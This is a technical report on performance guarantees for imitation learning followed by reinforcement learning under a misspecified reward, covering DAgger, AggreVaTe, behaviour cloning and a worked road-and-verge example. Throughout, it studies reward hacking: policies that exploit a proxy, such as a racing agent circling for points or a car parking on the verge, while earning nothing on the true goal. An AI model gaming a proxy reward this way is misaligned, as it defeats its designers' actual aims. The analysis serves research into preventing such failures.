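# Performance guarantees for imitation followed by reinforcement learning when the reward is wrong

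## Experts, wrong rewards and what a performance bound promises

Imitation learning trains a program to copy an expert, such as a human driver or a larger language model. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error on a numerical reward. Developers of many systems use imitation first to get a competent starting point, then use reinforcement learning to try to improve on it. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) describes imitation as central to robotics and to language modelling, where developers train small models to reproduce the outputs of large ones.

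The theory of these methods consists largely of performance bounds, which are inequalities that relate the learned policy's total reward to that of the expert or another policy. For methods that train on a reward, the bound applies to that reward, which often captures only part of what the designers want. A correct theorem may therefore not establish how well the system does by the designers' own standard. How much it still guarantees depends on how the reward is wrong and which situations the trained policy encounters.

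### Policies, returns and two rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. An episode consists of T decisions, and T is called the horizon. The return J(π) is the expected sum of the T rewards. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, use costs between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, which changes only the sign. Other authors let the process run forever and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ below 1. The quantity 1/(1−γ) then takes the place of T.

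The expert is the policy that the learner imitates, and it need not be optimal. The true reward r represents what the designers want and is usually unavailable during training. Training uses the proxy reward r̂. Any difference between r and r̂ is reward misspecification.

A policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy visits each state-action pair. The policy's return is the sum, over all pairs, of visit frequency times reward. Changing the reward doesn't change a fixed policy's visit frequencies, so its true and proxy returns differ by the sum of the reward errors, each weighted by how often the policy visits that pair.

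### How a reward goes wrong

A reward may omit part of the goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks two cleaning plans in the wrong order, although it sometimes scores them equally when their true values differ. A proxy that counts only the attic can reverse the order, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (true value 1) above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen (true value 2). Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair is hackable unless one reward is constant or the two rank all policies alike.

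A reward that leaves things out can do unlimited damage when those things compete for resources with the rewarded ones. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that if optimisation of such a proxy converges, it drives every unmentioned attribute to its minimum. Skalse and colleagues point out that the setting assumes decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost, so the result does not cover every environment. In experiments for *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments, and the true reward dropped in five of the nine. It dropped in one of the four cases where the proxy put the wrong weights on the right aims, and in three of the four where the proxy used different criteria from the true reward, for instance by ignoring the political cost of pandemic rules.

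A reward may also contain estimation error. Developers often fit a reward model to human comparisons, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lists noise, inconsistency and dependence on context among the weaknesses of that feedback. The effect depends on which outputs are scored wrongly. If a bad output scores above the best one, maximising the proxy can teach the model to produce it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies a slower kind of harm, in which training stalls near a bad output with a middling score on the way to higher-scoring ones.

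Finally, a reward may have exploitable states, where the proxy is high and the true reward is close to zero. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, cite a boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon and kept hitting the same targets while losing every race. They also imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and gives the maximum reading. Their impossibility theorem shows why some assumption about the error is needed. For any true reward between 0 and 1 and any pattern of corruption, the reversed reward (1 minus the original) with a matching reversed corruption produces the same observations. An agent with no further information cannot tell the two cases apart, and its worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

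One proxy can have all of these faults. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as what happens when optimising a proxy pushes the true return below that of the reference policy, the policy from which training started. The reference policy is usually a trained imitation of an expert.

### The road and the verge

A simple, invented process with two states illustrates the problem. A car starts on the road and makes T = 10 decisions.

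| State | Action | True reward | Proxy reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | drive | 1 | 1 | road |
| Road | swerve | 0 | 1.2 | verge |
| Verge | stay | 0 | 1.2 | verge |
| Verge | return | 0 | 0 | road |

The expert drives, and returns to the road if it is on the verge. It earns a return of 10 under both rewards. The best policy for the proxy immediately swerves onto the verge and stays there for the remaining nine decisions, earning a proxy return of 12 and a true return of 0.

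### Nearly as good, locally optimal, better

Performance bounds differ in what they compare the learned policy with. The most modest guarantee is that the policy will be nearly as good as the expert. Viano and colleagues define this as a shortfall in return of at most ε, with probability at least 1−δ. DAgger, which trains on the expert's choices in states the learner has reached, is meant to provide this guarantee without using a reward. Ross and Bagnell prove a version for AggreVaTe, which trains on the expert's cost-to-go, the expected total cost after an action if the expert then takes over. After enough rounds of training, the learned policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most Tε. Here ε is how far the best policy in the learner's class falls short of always choosing the action with the lowest cost-to-go.

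A guarantee of local optimality does not compare the policy with the expert. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an algorithm that repeatedly mixes a small share of an improved policy into the current one. With high probability, each update raises the return from a chosen distribution of starting states, and the algorithm stops after a bounded number of updates, when no alternative policy offers more than a small average gain over the states that the current policy visits. A much better policy may still exist. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With a chain of length 50, a policy that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero until it does.

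A theorem can guarantee better performance than the expert's only if the learner can reach a better policy. Ross and Bagnell's second algorithm, NRPI, starts its trials from a given distribution of states, such as the expert's. In the limit, its cost is at most that of any rival policy in the class plus T·Q_max·D, where T is the number of steps in an episode, Q_max is the largest possible cost-to-go, and D is the average distance between the rival's state distribution and the given one. With T = 10 and costs of up to 1 per step, Q_max can be 10, which makes the penalty 100·D. The total cost of an episode cannot exceed 10, so the bound is vacuous once D reaches 0.1, and D can be as large as 2. Ross and Bagnell note that the guarantee is meaningful only when the two distributions are very close.

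These claims all hold for whichever reward the theorem uses. The policy that sits on the verge has a true return of 0, yet under the proxy reward it is at least as good as the expert, locally optimal and better than the expert.

### The performance difference lemma

Most of the proofs rest on one identity, which Viano and colleagues trace to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford. Let Q′(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following policy π′ from then on, and let V′(s) be the expected total from following π′ straight away. Both depend on how many decisions remain. The advantage A′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − V′(s) is what one gains by choosing a once instead of acting as π′ would. For any two policies,

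J(π) − J(π′) equals the sum over t = 1, …, T of the expected value of A′(sₜ, aₜ), where π generates the states and actions.

So the gap in return between π and π′ is the sum of the expected advantages, computed for π′, of π's decisions in the states that π visits. Ross and Bagnell prove this by considering the policy that follows π for the first t steps and π′ afterwards. At t = 0 this policy is π′, and at t = T it is π. Increasing t by one replaces one decision of π′ with one of π, in a state that π has reached, and changes the return by the expected advantage of that decision. These changes add up to the gap.

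In the road example, π is the policy that swerves and stays, and π′ is the expert. Under the true reward, swerving has an advantage of −2 relative to the expert, with −1 for the swerve and −1 for the expert's trip back. Each of the next eight decisions to stay has an advantage of −1, because it delays the trip back by a step. The last has an advantage of 0, because it is too late to go back and earn anything. These add up to −10, as they should. Under the proxy, the same decisions have advantages of −0.8, then 0.2 eight times, then 1.2, which add up to +2.

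*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) states the lemma for every reward function, so it holds for the true reward as well as for the proxy. The states in the sum are the same in both cases, and only the advantages change. Those states are the ones π visits, which creates what Kakade and Langford call a measure mismatch. An algorithm that has made all advantages small on the states it currently visits has learned little about advantages on the states a better policy would visit.

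### A small error everywhere costs at most 2Te

Suppose that proxy and true reward differ by at most e for every state and action. Over T steps a policy's proxy return then differs from its true return by at most Te. A comparison involves two policies, each with an error of up to Te, and therefore

J_r(π) − J_r(π′) ≥ J_r̂(π) − J_r̂(π′) − 2Te,

where J_r is the true return and J_r̂ the proxy return. Any bound between two policies, whatever its proof, carries over from the proxy to the true reward with a loss of at most 2Te. If a policy beats the expert by 2 on the proxy, with T = 10 and e = 0.05, it beats the expert by at least 1 on the true reward. By the same inequality, the policy that is best for the proxy falls at most 2Te short of the best true return.

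The step from e to Te is a special case of the simulation lemma. *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023) gives a finite-horizon version, in which the reward error is summed over the steps the policy itself takes. In the discounted version in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), the corresponding term is e/(1−γ).

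The loss reaches its worst case of 2Te when the proxy overrates one policy by e at every step and underrates the other by as much. An error that is the same everywhere cancels and causes no loss. If both rewards score only the finished result, as with a pass or fail mark on a language model's answer, the error enters once per episode and the worst-case loss is 2e. The factor T matters most where a policy can collect the same error repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a proxy that gives slight credit to an intermediate state on the way to a goal worth M. An agent that stays in the intermediate state averages M/20 per step. Reaching the goal yields M once and then commits the agent to a very long stay in an ordinary state, so the policy that maximises the average proxy reward never leaves the intermediate state.

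### Why accuracy on the expert's states is not enough

The 2Te result holds only if the error is small everywhere, and few proxies meet that condition. Everitt and colleagues considered the condition but set it aside because all of their examples violate it. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise object that in many realistic cases of hacking, the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. A designer can more plausibly check the error on the expert's own behaviour, because there are data on it.

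Let L(π) be the average size of the reward error over the states and actions that π visits, which is how *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* measures misalignment. The argument for the 2Te bound then gives a loss of at most T·L(π) + T·L(expert). Expert data limit only the second term. In the road example, L(expert) is 0 because the proxy is right about driving on the road, while L is 1.2 for the policy that swerves and stays. That policy scores 2 more than the expert on the proxy but 10 less on the true reward. This loss of 12 is the most that the first term allows.

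Checking the proxy for every action in the states the expert visits would not help. Suppose someone corrects the proxy for swerving to 0, so that it is accurate for every action on the road. A policy that swerves off the road and stays there still earns 9 × 1.2 = 10.8 on the proxy, more than the expert's 10, and its true return is still 0. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a similar failure with a learned reward. A designer fits a reward to samples of dirt, grass and target terrain and forgets that lava might exist. The fitted reward may be accurate on all three, but its value on lava is arbitrary, and a robot that maximises it will probably end up in the lava.

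Limiting where the trained policy goes would restore a bound. If π visits no state-action pair more than C times as often as the expert does, then L(π) is at most C·L(expert), and the loss is at most (C + 1)·T·L(expert). Language model fine-tuning commonly uses penalties on distance from a reference policy to keep the trained policy near familiar behaviour. In the road example, no finite C exists for a policy that swerves even occasionally, because the expert never swerves.

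## DAgger: a bound that never uses the reward

A learner that only copies an expert doesn't use a reward, so an error in the reward cannot affect it. However, a small copying mistake can take the learner into states where it has no examples to follow. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) reduces this risk by asking the expert what to do in the states the learner has reached.

### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

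Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. Developers record the states an expert encounters and the action it takes in each, then train a classifier to predict the action from the state. This classifier is the policy, and its error rate ε is the share of the expert's states in which it picks a different action from the expert.

Supervised learning theory assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. A policy breaks this assumption because its actions determine what it sees next. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the effect informally. Over a horizon of T steps, a learner that errs with probability ε at each step makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, it loses up to T − t + 1. Summed over t, the expected loss is roughly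 T²ε/2 when Tε is small, and it can't exceed T. This growth with the square of the horizon is called compounding error.

In the road-and-verge example, the expert never visits the verge, so its demonstrations don't show what to do there. Suppose a cloned policy on the road swerves onto the verge 1% of the time and then stays there. Over 10 decisions, it loses an average of 0.53 of a true return of 10. Over 100 decisions, it loses about 37 of 100, so making the horizon 10 times as long makes the loss about 70 times as large.

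Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that, with costs between 0 and 1 per step, the cloned policy's total cost generally exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. In some problems the excess does grow with T². The best-known example, from an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell, fixes the learner's error rate regardless of how much data it had. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves that example perfectly after a single demonstration.

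The error can grow faster when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the horizon when the system may be unstable, and that longer demonstrations don't help.

### How DAgger collects its data

DAgger repeats the following steps for N rounds.

1. Run a mixture of the expert and the current policy. At each step the expert chooses the action with probability β, and otherwise the learner does.
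2. Ask the expert which action it would take in every state visited, whoever was in control.
3. Add these labelled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Reduce β and start again.

The developers usually set β to 1 in the first round, which makes that round plain behaviour cloning. They can then lower β gradually, for instance by halving it each round, or drop it to 0 at once. The theory requires only that the average of β across rounds approaches 0 as the number of rounds grows. After the last round, the developers keep the policy that does best on validation data.

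Training on the whole collection makes DAgger a no-regret learner, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. The loss in each round is the current policy's disagreement with the expert on the states visited in that round. Once β is small, the policy itself produced these states. The best policy in the learner's class has error rate ε_N on all the states collected. At least one policy in the sequence does no worse than the average, so DAgger finds a policy whose error rate on its own states is at most ε_N plus terms that shrink as the rounds accumulate.

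The proof assumes a strongly convex loss. A count of disagreements is not convex, so in practice the learner minimises a smoother loss that is never smaller than that count.

### The bound and the true reward

From here on, let ε be the learner's rate of disagreement with the expert in the states the learner visits. Let u be the most that a single deviation can cost if the expert then resumes control. Ross and colleagues prove that

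J(π) ≥ J(expert) − u·T·ε.

The proof applies the performance difference lemma with the expert as the comparison policy, which writes the performance gap as a sum of advantages over the learner's decisions. A decision adds 0 to the sum if the learner picks the expert's action, and at worst −u otherwise. An episode contains Tε disagreements on average, so the learner's expected performance is at most u·T·ε below the expert's. For the policy that DAgger finds, ε_N replaces ε and the bound gains a constant that does not grow with T.

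DAgger trains without a reward, and the proof uses the reward only through u. The bound therefore holds for the same trained policy under every reward, including the true one, with each reward having its own u. Ross and colleagues wanted a bound for any cost function because the imitator may never observe the true one. A bound proved for a proxy reward, by contrast, weakens when applied to the true reward, by an amount that depends on the proxy's errors.

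In the road example, u is 2 under the true reward, because a swerve has an advantage of −2 relative to the expert. Over 10 decisions, a policy that disagrees with the expert in 1% of the states it visits therefore loses at most 2 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.2 out of 10. Over 100 decisions it loses at most 2, while the cloned policy loses 37. Under the proxy reward, u is 0.8, so the same policy loses at most 0.08 over 10 decisions. The policy that swerves and stays on the verge, which was best for the proxy, disagrees with the expert in every state and so has the highest possible imitation loss.

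To calculate the bound, the designers still need a value for u under the true reward. An upper limit on the damage from one deviation is enough, so they don't need the full reward function. That limit may be high, though. If there were no way back from the verge, u would be 10 and the bound would be 10 × 10 × 0.01 = 1, the same as T²ε for behaviour cloning.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on tasks where training did not use the measure of success. In the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, a human demonstrated steering on a track that floats in space, and the researchers counted falls per lap. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more data, because the extra laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes. After 20 rounds of SMILe, an earlier iterative method, the kart still fell about twice per lap. With DAgger, it almost never fell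 after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's state. Cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles because the expert, which always jumped well before reaching one, had never shown how to get free. DAgger's policies reached these positions during training and learned to escape them. On stages about 4,250 units long, they covered an average of 3,030 units when β halved each round and 2,980 when β dropped to 0 at once.

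The gain was smaller on handwritten words, where the learner predicts one letter at a time and uses its previous prediction as part of the next input. Accuracy per letter was 83.6% with ordinary supervised training and 85.5% with DAgger. A wrong prediction affects only a small part of the next input, so errors compound less and DAgger has less to correct.

### When asking the expert helps

DAgger's advantage over behaviour cloning depends on u, which later work calls the recoverability constant. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares three kinds of problem. If the expert can recover in one step, behaviour cloning can still lose on the order of T²ε. If recovery takes k steps, DAgger loses on the order of kTε. If recovery is impossible, every method can lose on the order of T²ε. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) adds that when u grows in proportion to T, a learner's loss stays linear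 in T only if its error rate shrinks as 1/T.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, with S possible states and N episodes, some problem forces a loss on the order of S·T²/N, even if the learner can query the expert as it acts. The learner can only guess what the expert would do in states it has never reached, so DAgger cannot beat behaviour cloning on such problems.

Behaviour cloning is also good enough for some problems. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for training language models. They assume a deterministic expert that the learner can represent exactly. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1−δ, the learner's expected total reward after n demonstrations is at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n below the expert's, where |Π| is the number of policies in the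 class. With rewards of up to 1 per step, R equals the horizon T, and the bound grows linearly in T if |Π| does not depend on T, as is typical when policies use the same parameters at every step.

The older argument bounds the error rate per step, and its final bound has two factors of the horizon T. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that an episode contains any disagreement. This probability is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control, since the two act identically until they first disagree. An episode with a disagreement loses at most R in reward, so there is no second factor of T. This guarantee does not use the reward either, except for its range. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the cloned policies' loss, scaled for episode length, did not grow with the horizon.

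*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that without the assumption that the learner can represent the expert, cloning with the logarithmic loss again performs worse as the horizon grows. Viano and colleagues describe a related result in which every method that fits a policy to fixed demonstrations needs exponentially many samples. An algorithm called NAIL avoids this by also querying the expert.

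### What pure imitation gives up

DAgger's training loss weights all disagreements with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell give the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. A policy that drives off at the first step disagrees with the expert once, then agrees at every later step because the expert also goes straight once the car is falling. Its error rate over 10 steps is 10%. A policy that stays on the road but steers a little differently from the expert half of the time has an error rate of 50%, so its training loss is higher. The bound is still correct for the first policy, but it is useless because u is 10 and u·T·ε is 10 × 10 × 0.1 = 10, the whole return. AggreVaTe addresses this by weighting each disagreement by its cost-to-go, but it requires a cost function.

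The guarantee is also relative to the expert. A perfect copy of a careless driver earns the same true return as that driver, and the theorem guarantees nothing better. Improving on the expert requires further information about what counts as better.

The expert's advice may also be hard to obtain. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so people struggle to give good corrections. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the expert decide when to take over and hand control back.

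### An expert the learner cannot copy

More rounds of DAgger cannot reduce the error rate below that of the best policy in the learner's class. Ross and Bagnell describe an expert who takes a short, narrow road between cliffs, although a longer, safe road exists. The learner would fall off the narrow road with any policy in its class. They present this as a weakness of AggreVaTe, but copying the expert's actions has the same flaw, because the expert always chooses the narrow road at the fork.

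One remedy is "DAgger by coaching" (Attia and Dayan, 2018, *Global overview of Imitation Learning*), in which a coach replaces the expert's action with one that is easier for the learner and not much worse. The coach picks the action by weighing the learner's preference for it against its cost. This brings a cost back into training, and the designers may get it wrong.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) analyses the problem in general. The misspecification is in the policy class, not the reward. The learner cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour everywhere, for instance because a robot's body or sensors differ from a person's. The paper assumes that the true reward, though unknown, belongs to a known class of rewards with values between 0 and 1. For driving, the class might include rewards for keeping to the centre of the lane and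 obeying the speed limit. The learner tries to minimise its shortfall from the expert under the worst reward in this class. Unlike DAgger's bound, the resulting guarantee does not cover a true reward that depends on something no reward in the class expresses.

The first algorithm, STILE, picks the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's. Its loss grows only linearly with the horizon, but it needs a known model of the environment and compares every pair of policies, which is impossible for neural networks. A lower bound from earlier work shows that no efficient method exists without further assumptions. With T binary decisions, there can be up to 2ᵀ candidate policies, and in some problems the number of queries needed to find a near-optimal one is proportional to the number of candidates, even if the learner can ask for the expert's Q-values.

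Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add a condition on the policy class. The completeness error ε_Π measures how much advantage the learner loses by having to choose a single policy from the class instead of the best action at each state. The advantage is relative to the learner's current policy and averaged over the expert's states, and ε_Π is the largest such loss over all current policies and all rewards in the reward class. It is small if the learner can always make nearly the best available improvement, even when it can't copy the expert's actions.

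Their second algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between two updates. One adjusts a learned reward to separate the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The other improves the policy on that reward by reinforcement learning, with episodes that start from the expert's states so that the learner need not find them by itself. With unlimited expert data, n rounds and |R| rewards in the class, the shortfall under the true reward is at most

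T·ε_Π + T²·ε_opt + T·√(ln|R|/n),

where ε_opt is the error of the reinforcement learning step. More computation reduces ε_opt, and more rounds shrink the last term. The first term is a fixed property of the problem. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe it as linear in the horizon when ε_Π stays bounded by a constant. Since the total return is at most T, however, the bound is informative only if that constant is below 1.

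The expert's states may be poor starting points if the learner cannot reach them. The analysis supports starting instead from states that the best policy in the learner's class would visit, which can come from other recorded data. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. GUITAR, starting from such states, was the only interactive method to solve it. In other tasks, where the learner's limbs and joints differed from the expert's, GUITAR learned faster than a method that always began at the normal starting point, and behaviour cloning consistently performed badly. These conditions favoured GUITAR, because the extra data in the main experiments came from the best policy the learner could execute, which is what designers are looking for in practice.

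The completeness condition also does not account for whether any policy can recover from a mistake. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that it fails to capture cliff-like problems, where a single mistake cannot be undone. They leave open whether the expert's ability to recover, on which DAgger's u depends, is the right measure of difficulty for a learner that cannot imitate the expert.

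## AggreVaTe: what a wrong cost does to the bound

AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2014, uses the expert's cost-to-go where DAgger counts disagreements with the expert. The learner can then prioritize avoiding the mistakes with the highest cost, and it can sometimes beat the expert. But if the cost function is a proxy, the guarantee applies only to the proxy cost.

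### How AggreVaTe collects costs

Each training example comes from one episode:

1. Run the current policy from the start up to a random time t.
2. At time t, try an action, for instance a random one.
3. Let the expert control the rest of the episode.
4. Record the state, the time, the action and the total cost from t onwards.

The recorded total is an estimate of the expert's cost-to-go for that action. In the first round the expert also controls the steps before t. In later rounds it may still take each of those steps with a small probability β. Like DAgger, AggreVaTe trains each new policy on all the data so far, and after N rounds it keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

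The training problem is cost-sensitive classification, where the data give each label its own cost, whereas ordinary classification assigns a cost of 1 to every wrong label. One simple method fits a regression model that predicts the cost-to-go from the state, time and action. The policy then picks the action with the lowest predicted cost-to-go.

These examples are slow to collect, because a whole episode yields only one, while an episode of DAgger yields T. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and then refining the policy with a few rounds of AggreVaTe. Collecting examples is less of a burden in tasks such as parsing, where a program can often compute the expert's cost-to-go quickly.

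### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses two error terms. Both concern the states that the learner visited during the N rounds.

The class error ε_class measures the limits of the policy class. A policy's excess in a visited state is the cost-to-go of its action minus the lowest cost-to-go of any action in that state. ε_class is the smallest average excess that any single policy in the class achieves over all the rounds.

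The regret ε_regret measures how well the online learning works. It is the average cost-to-go of the actions that the N successive policies chose, each in its own round, minus the average for the single policy that does best over all rounds. With a no-regret learner, it goes to zero.

Let π̄ be the policy that picks one of the N learned policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Let Q_max be the expert's largest possible cost-to-go, and let β shrink at least as fast as (1−α)ⁱ⁻¹ over the rounds i. With unlimited data in each round, and with costs turned back into rewards so that J is a return, Theorem 2.1 reads

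J(π̄) ≥ J(expert) − T·(ε_class + ε_regret) − O(Q_max·T·log T / (αN)).

The best of the N policies does at least as well as π̄, since the best cannot be worse than the average.

The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, with the expert as the comparison policy. The shortfall of the policy from round i is T times the average, over the states it visits, of the cost-to-go of its action minus V, the expert's expected cost from the same state. The training data come from a mixture of this policy and the expert, which matches the policy's own behaviour except in episodes where the expert takes at least one step. Such episodes have probability at most Tβ, so averaging over the training states instead of the policy's own states changes the total by at most 2·T·Q_max·min(1, Tβ).

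Averaging over the rounds and applying the definition of regret replaces the N policies with the best single policy in the class, plus ε_regret. The last step replaces V with the lowest cost-to-go in each state, which can only weaken the bound because V is never below that value. The remaining average is ε_class. The terms in β add up to the final term, which vanishes as N grows.

That last step discards any improvement over the expert. If the expert's action is not the lowest-cost one, a policy that picks the lowest-cost action does better than the expert. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) measures the class error against the expert's action instead. This error can be negative, and the bound then guarantees a policy better than the expert.

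With limited data the guarantee is weaker. For random exploration and regression, Ross and Bagnell prove a shortfall of at most 2·√|A|·T times the square root of the regression errors, plus terms that vanish, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions, ten steps and a total regression error of 0.01, this comes to about 2.8. Reducing the regression error to a quarter only halves this figure. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, gives the number of episodes AggreVaTe needs when the expert belongs to the learner's class Π and the total reward is at most 1. AggreVaTe then needs on the order of T²·log(|Π|/δ)/ε² episodes to come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1−δ, with one query to the expert per action in each episode.

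### A proxy in place of the true cost

Now suppose the recorded costs come from a proxy. The derivation below is this report's own and adds one step to the proof above.

Let A be the expert's advantage function under the true reward, and Â the one under the proxy. Let Ĵ be the proxy return. The performance difference lemma holds for both rewards:

J(π) − J(expert) = T · (average of A over π's decisions)

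Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(expert) = T · (average of Â over π's decisions)

Both averages run over the same states and actions. Let G(π) be the average of Â − A over those decisions. Subtracting one line from the other gives

J(π) − J(expert) = Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(expert) − T·G(π).

Theorem 2.1 limits the proxy difference on the right, so for the true reward

J(π̄) ≥ J(expert) − T·(ε_class + ε_regret) − T·G(π̄) − (the term that vanishes with N).

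Here ε_class and ε_regret are computed from the proxy costs. More rounds and more data shrink ε_regret, and a richer policy class shrinks ε_class, but none of these necessarily shrinks G. A richer class may increase G by giving the learner more ways to reach actions whose proxy costs are too low. A regression model that predicts the proxy costs perfectly has no regression error, even if those costs are wrong.

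Over a whole episode, T·G(π) is the reward error that π collects minus the error that the expert collects. If the proxy is within e of the true reward everywhere, T·G(π) is at most 2Te, as for any other method. Writing T·G(π) in terms of advantages shows how much each decision contributes. The gap Â − A for an action is the reward error if the learner takes that action and the expert finishes the episode, minus the error if the expert acts from that same state onward. Designers could estimate this gap from episodes that AggreVaTe already runs, by having people score a sample of expert continuations. They would have to sample from states the learner visits, because G does not depend on how accurate the proxy is elsewhere.

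Choosing the final policy by its proxy score on validation data favours whichever candidate the proxy overrates most, and that candidate's G may be far above the average for π̄. If people instead judge the N candidates accurately by the true reward, the one they choose is at least as good as π̄ on that reward.

Cheng and Boots obtain DAgger as a special case of AggreVaTe by setting the cost to the distance between the learner's action and the expert's. This cost is itself a proxy, but an unusual one because the expert is optimal for it, so no deviation has a positive proxy advantage. If the cost of each disagreement is 1, Â is −1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, while the true advantage A is at least −u, where u is the largest true loss from one deviation. So A ≥ u·Â, and summing this over an episode gives DAgger's bound of u·T·ε. The same argument works for any proxy whose advantages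 satisfy this inequality for some positive u. It fails if the proxy gives a positive advantage to an action that is truly worse than the expert's.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Some very inaccurate proxies still leave G at zero. The best-known kind comes from potential-based shaping, in which a designer assigns every state a number, called its potential, and adds to each step's reward the next state's potential minus the current state's. Over a series of steps, the added terms sum to the last potential minus the first. If all episodes end at the same potential, this sum is the same whether or not there is a deviation before the expert continues, so Â equals A. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) uses a discounted version of this shaping and credits Ng and colleagues (1999) with the proof that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

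In the road-and-verge example, a potential of 5 on the verge adds 5 to the reward for swerving and subtracts 5 from the reward for returning. The proxy is wrong by 5 on both actions, but a swerve followed by the expert's return still has an advantage of −2. The condition on the end of the episode is essential because if the car can finish on the verge without losing the 5, a swerve at the last step gains 4 on the proxy.

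An error that depends only on the step number also cancels, because it is the same for every action. Random noise that averages to zero for each state and action leaves the expected cost-to-go unchanged, so its effect shrinks with more data. Doubling every reward changes the advantages, so G is generally not zero, but the ranking of actions stays the same. A non-zero G therefore shifts the bound but does not necessarily make the policy worse.

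Errors do not cancel if a deviation incurs them and the expert's continuation does not offset them. For example, the proxy may give a bonus for swerving, or omit a harm that outlasts the deviation. If a swerve punctures a tyre and the proxy omits punctures, the expert can steer back onto the road but cannot undo the damage, so the gap includes the whole remaining cost of the puncture.

### One swerve at a time

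The original road example, in which the proxy gives a reward of 1.2 for swerving and for staying on the verge, shows how much the expert's continuation protects the learner. Suppose the policy class contains every policy, including those that depend on how many decisions are left. With enough data from each state, AggreVaTe then picks the action with the highest proxy advantage. The table lists the advantages under this proxy and under one that gives 2.2 instead of 1.2.

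| Decision | True advantage | Proxy advantage (1.2) | Proxy advantage (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve, two or more decisions left | −2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Swerve, last decision | −1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Stay on the verge, two or more decisions left | −1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Stay on the verge, last decision | 0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

With the proxy of 1.2, an early swerve earns 1.2, but the expert then spends a step recovering, so the total is 0.8 less than the 2 earned by driving for both steps. At the last decision there is no recovery step, and swerving earns 0.2 more than driving. AggreVaTe's policy therefore drives nine times and swerves once, for a true return of 9, while the policy that is best for the proxy has a true return of 0. The bound is exact here, because AggreVaTe's policy beats the expert by 0.2 on the proxy, and subtracting T·G = 1.2 gives −1, the actual difference between its true return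 and the expert's.

A policy that does not observe how many decisions are left must treat all ten alike. Swerving has an average advantage of −0.7 over the ten, so this policy always drives and earns the full 10.

When the proxy reward on the verge is 2.2 per step, swerving early and then letting the expert steer back to the road gains 0.2, so AggreVaTe's policy swerves at the first decision. Once on the verge, staying has an advantage of 1.2, so the policy stays to the end. Its proxy return is 22 and its true return is 0. The expert's continuation therefore protects only against exploits that do not raise the proxy return after one deviation. In this example, full optimisation leaves the road at once when the proxy reward on the verge exceeds 1 per step, and AggreVaTe does so when it exceeds 2.

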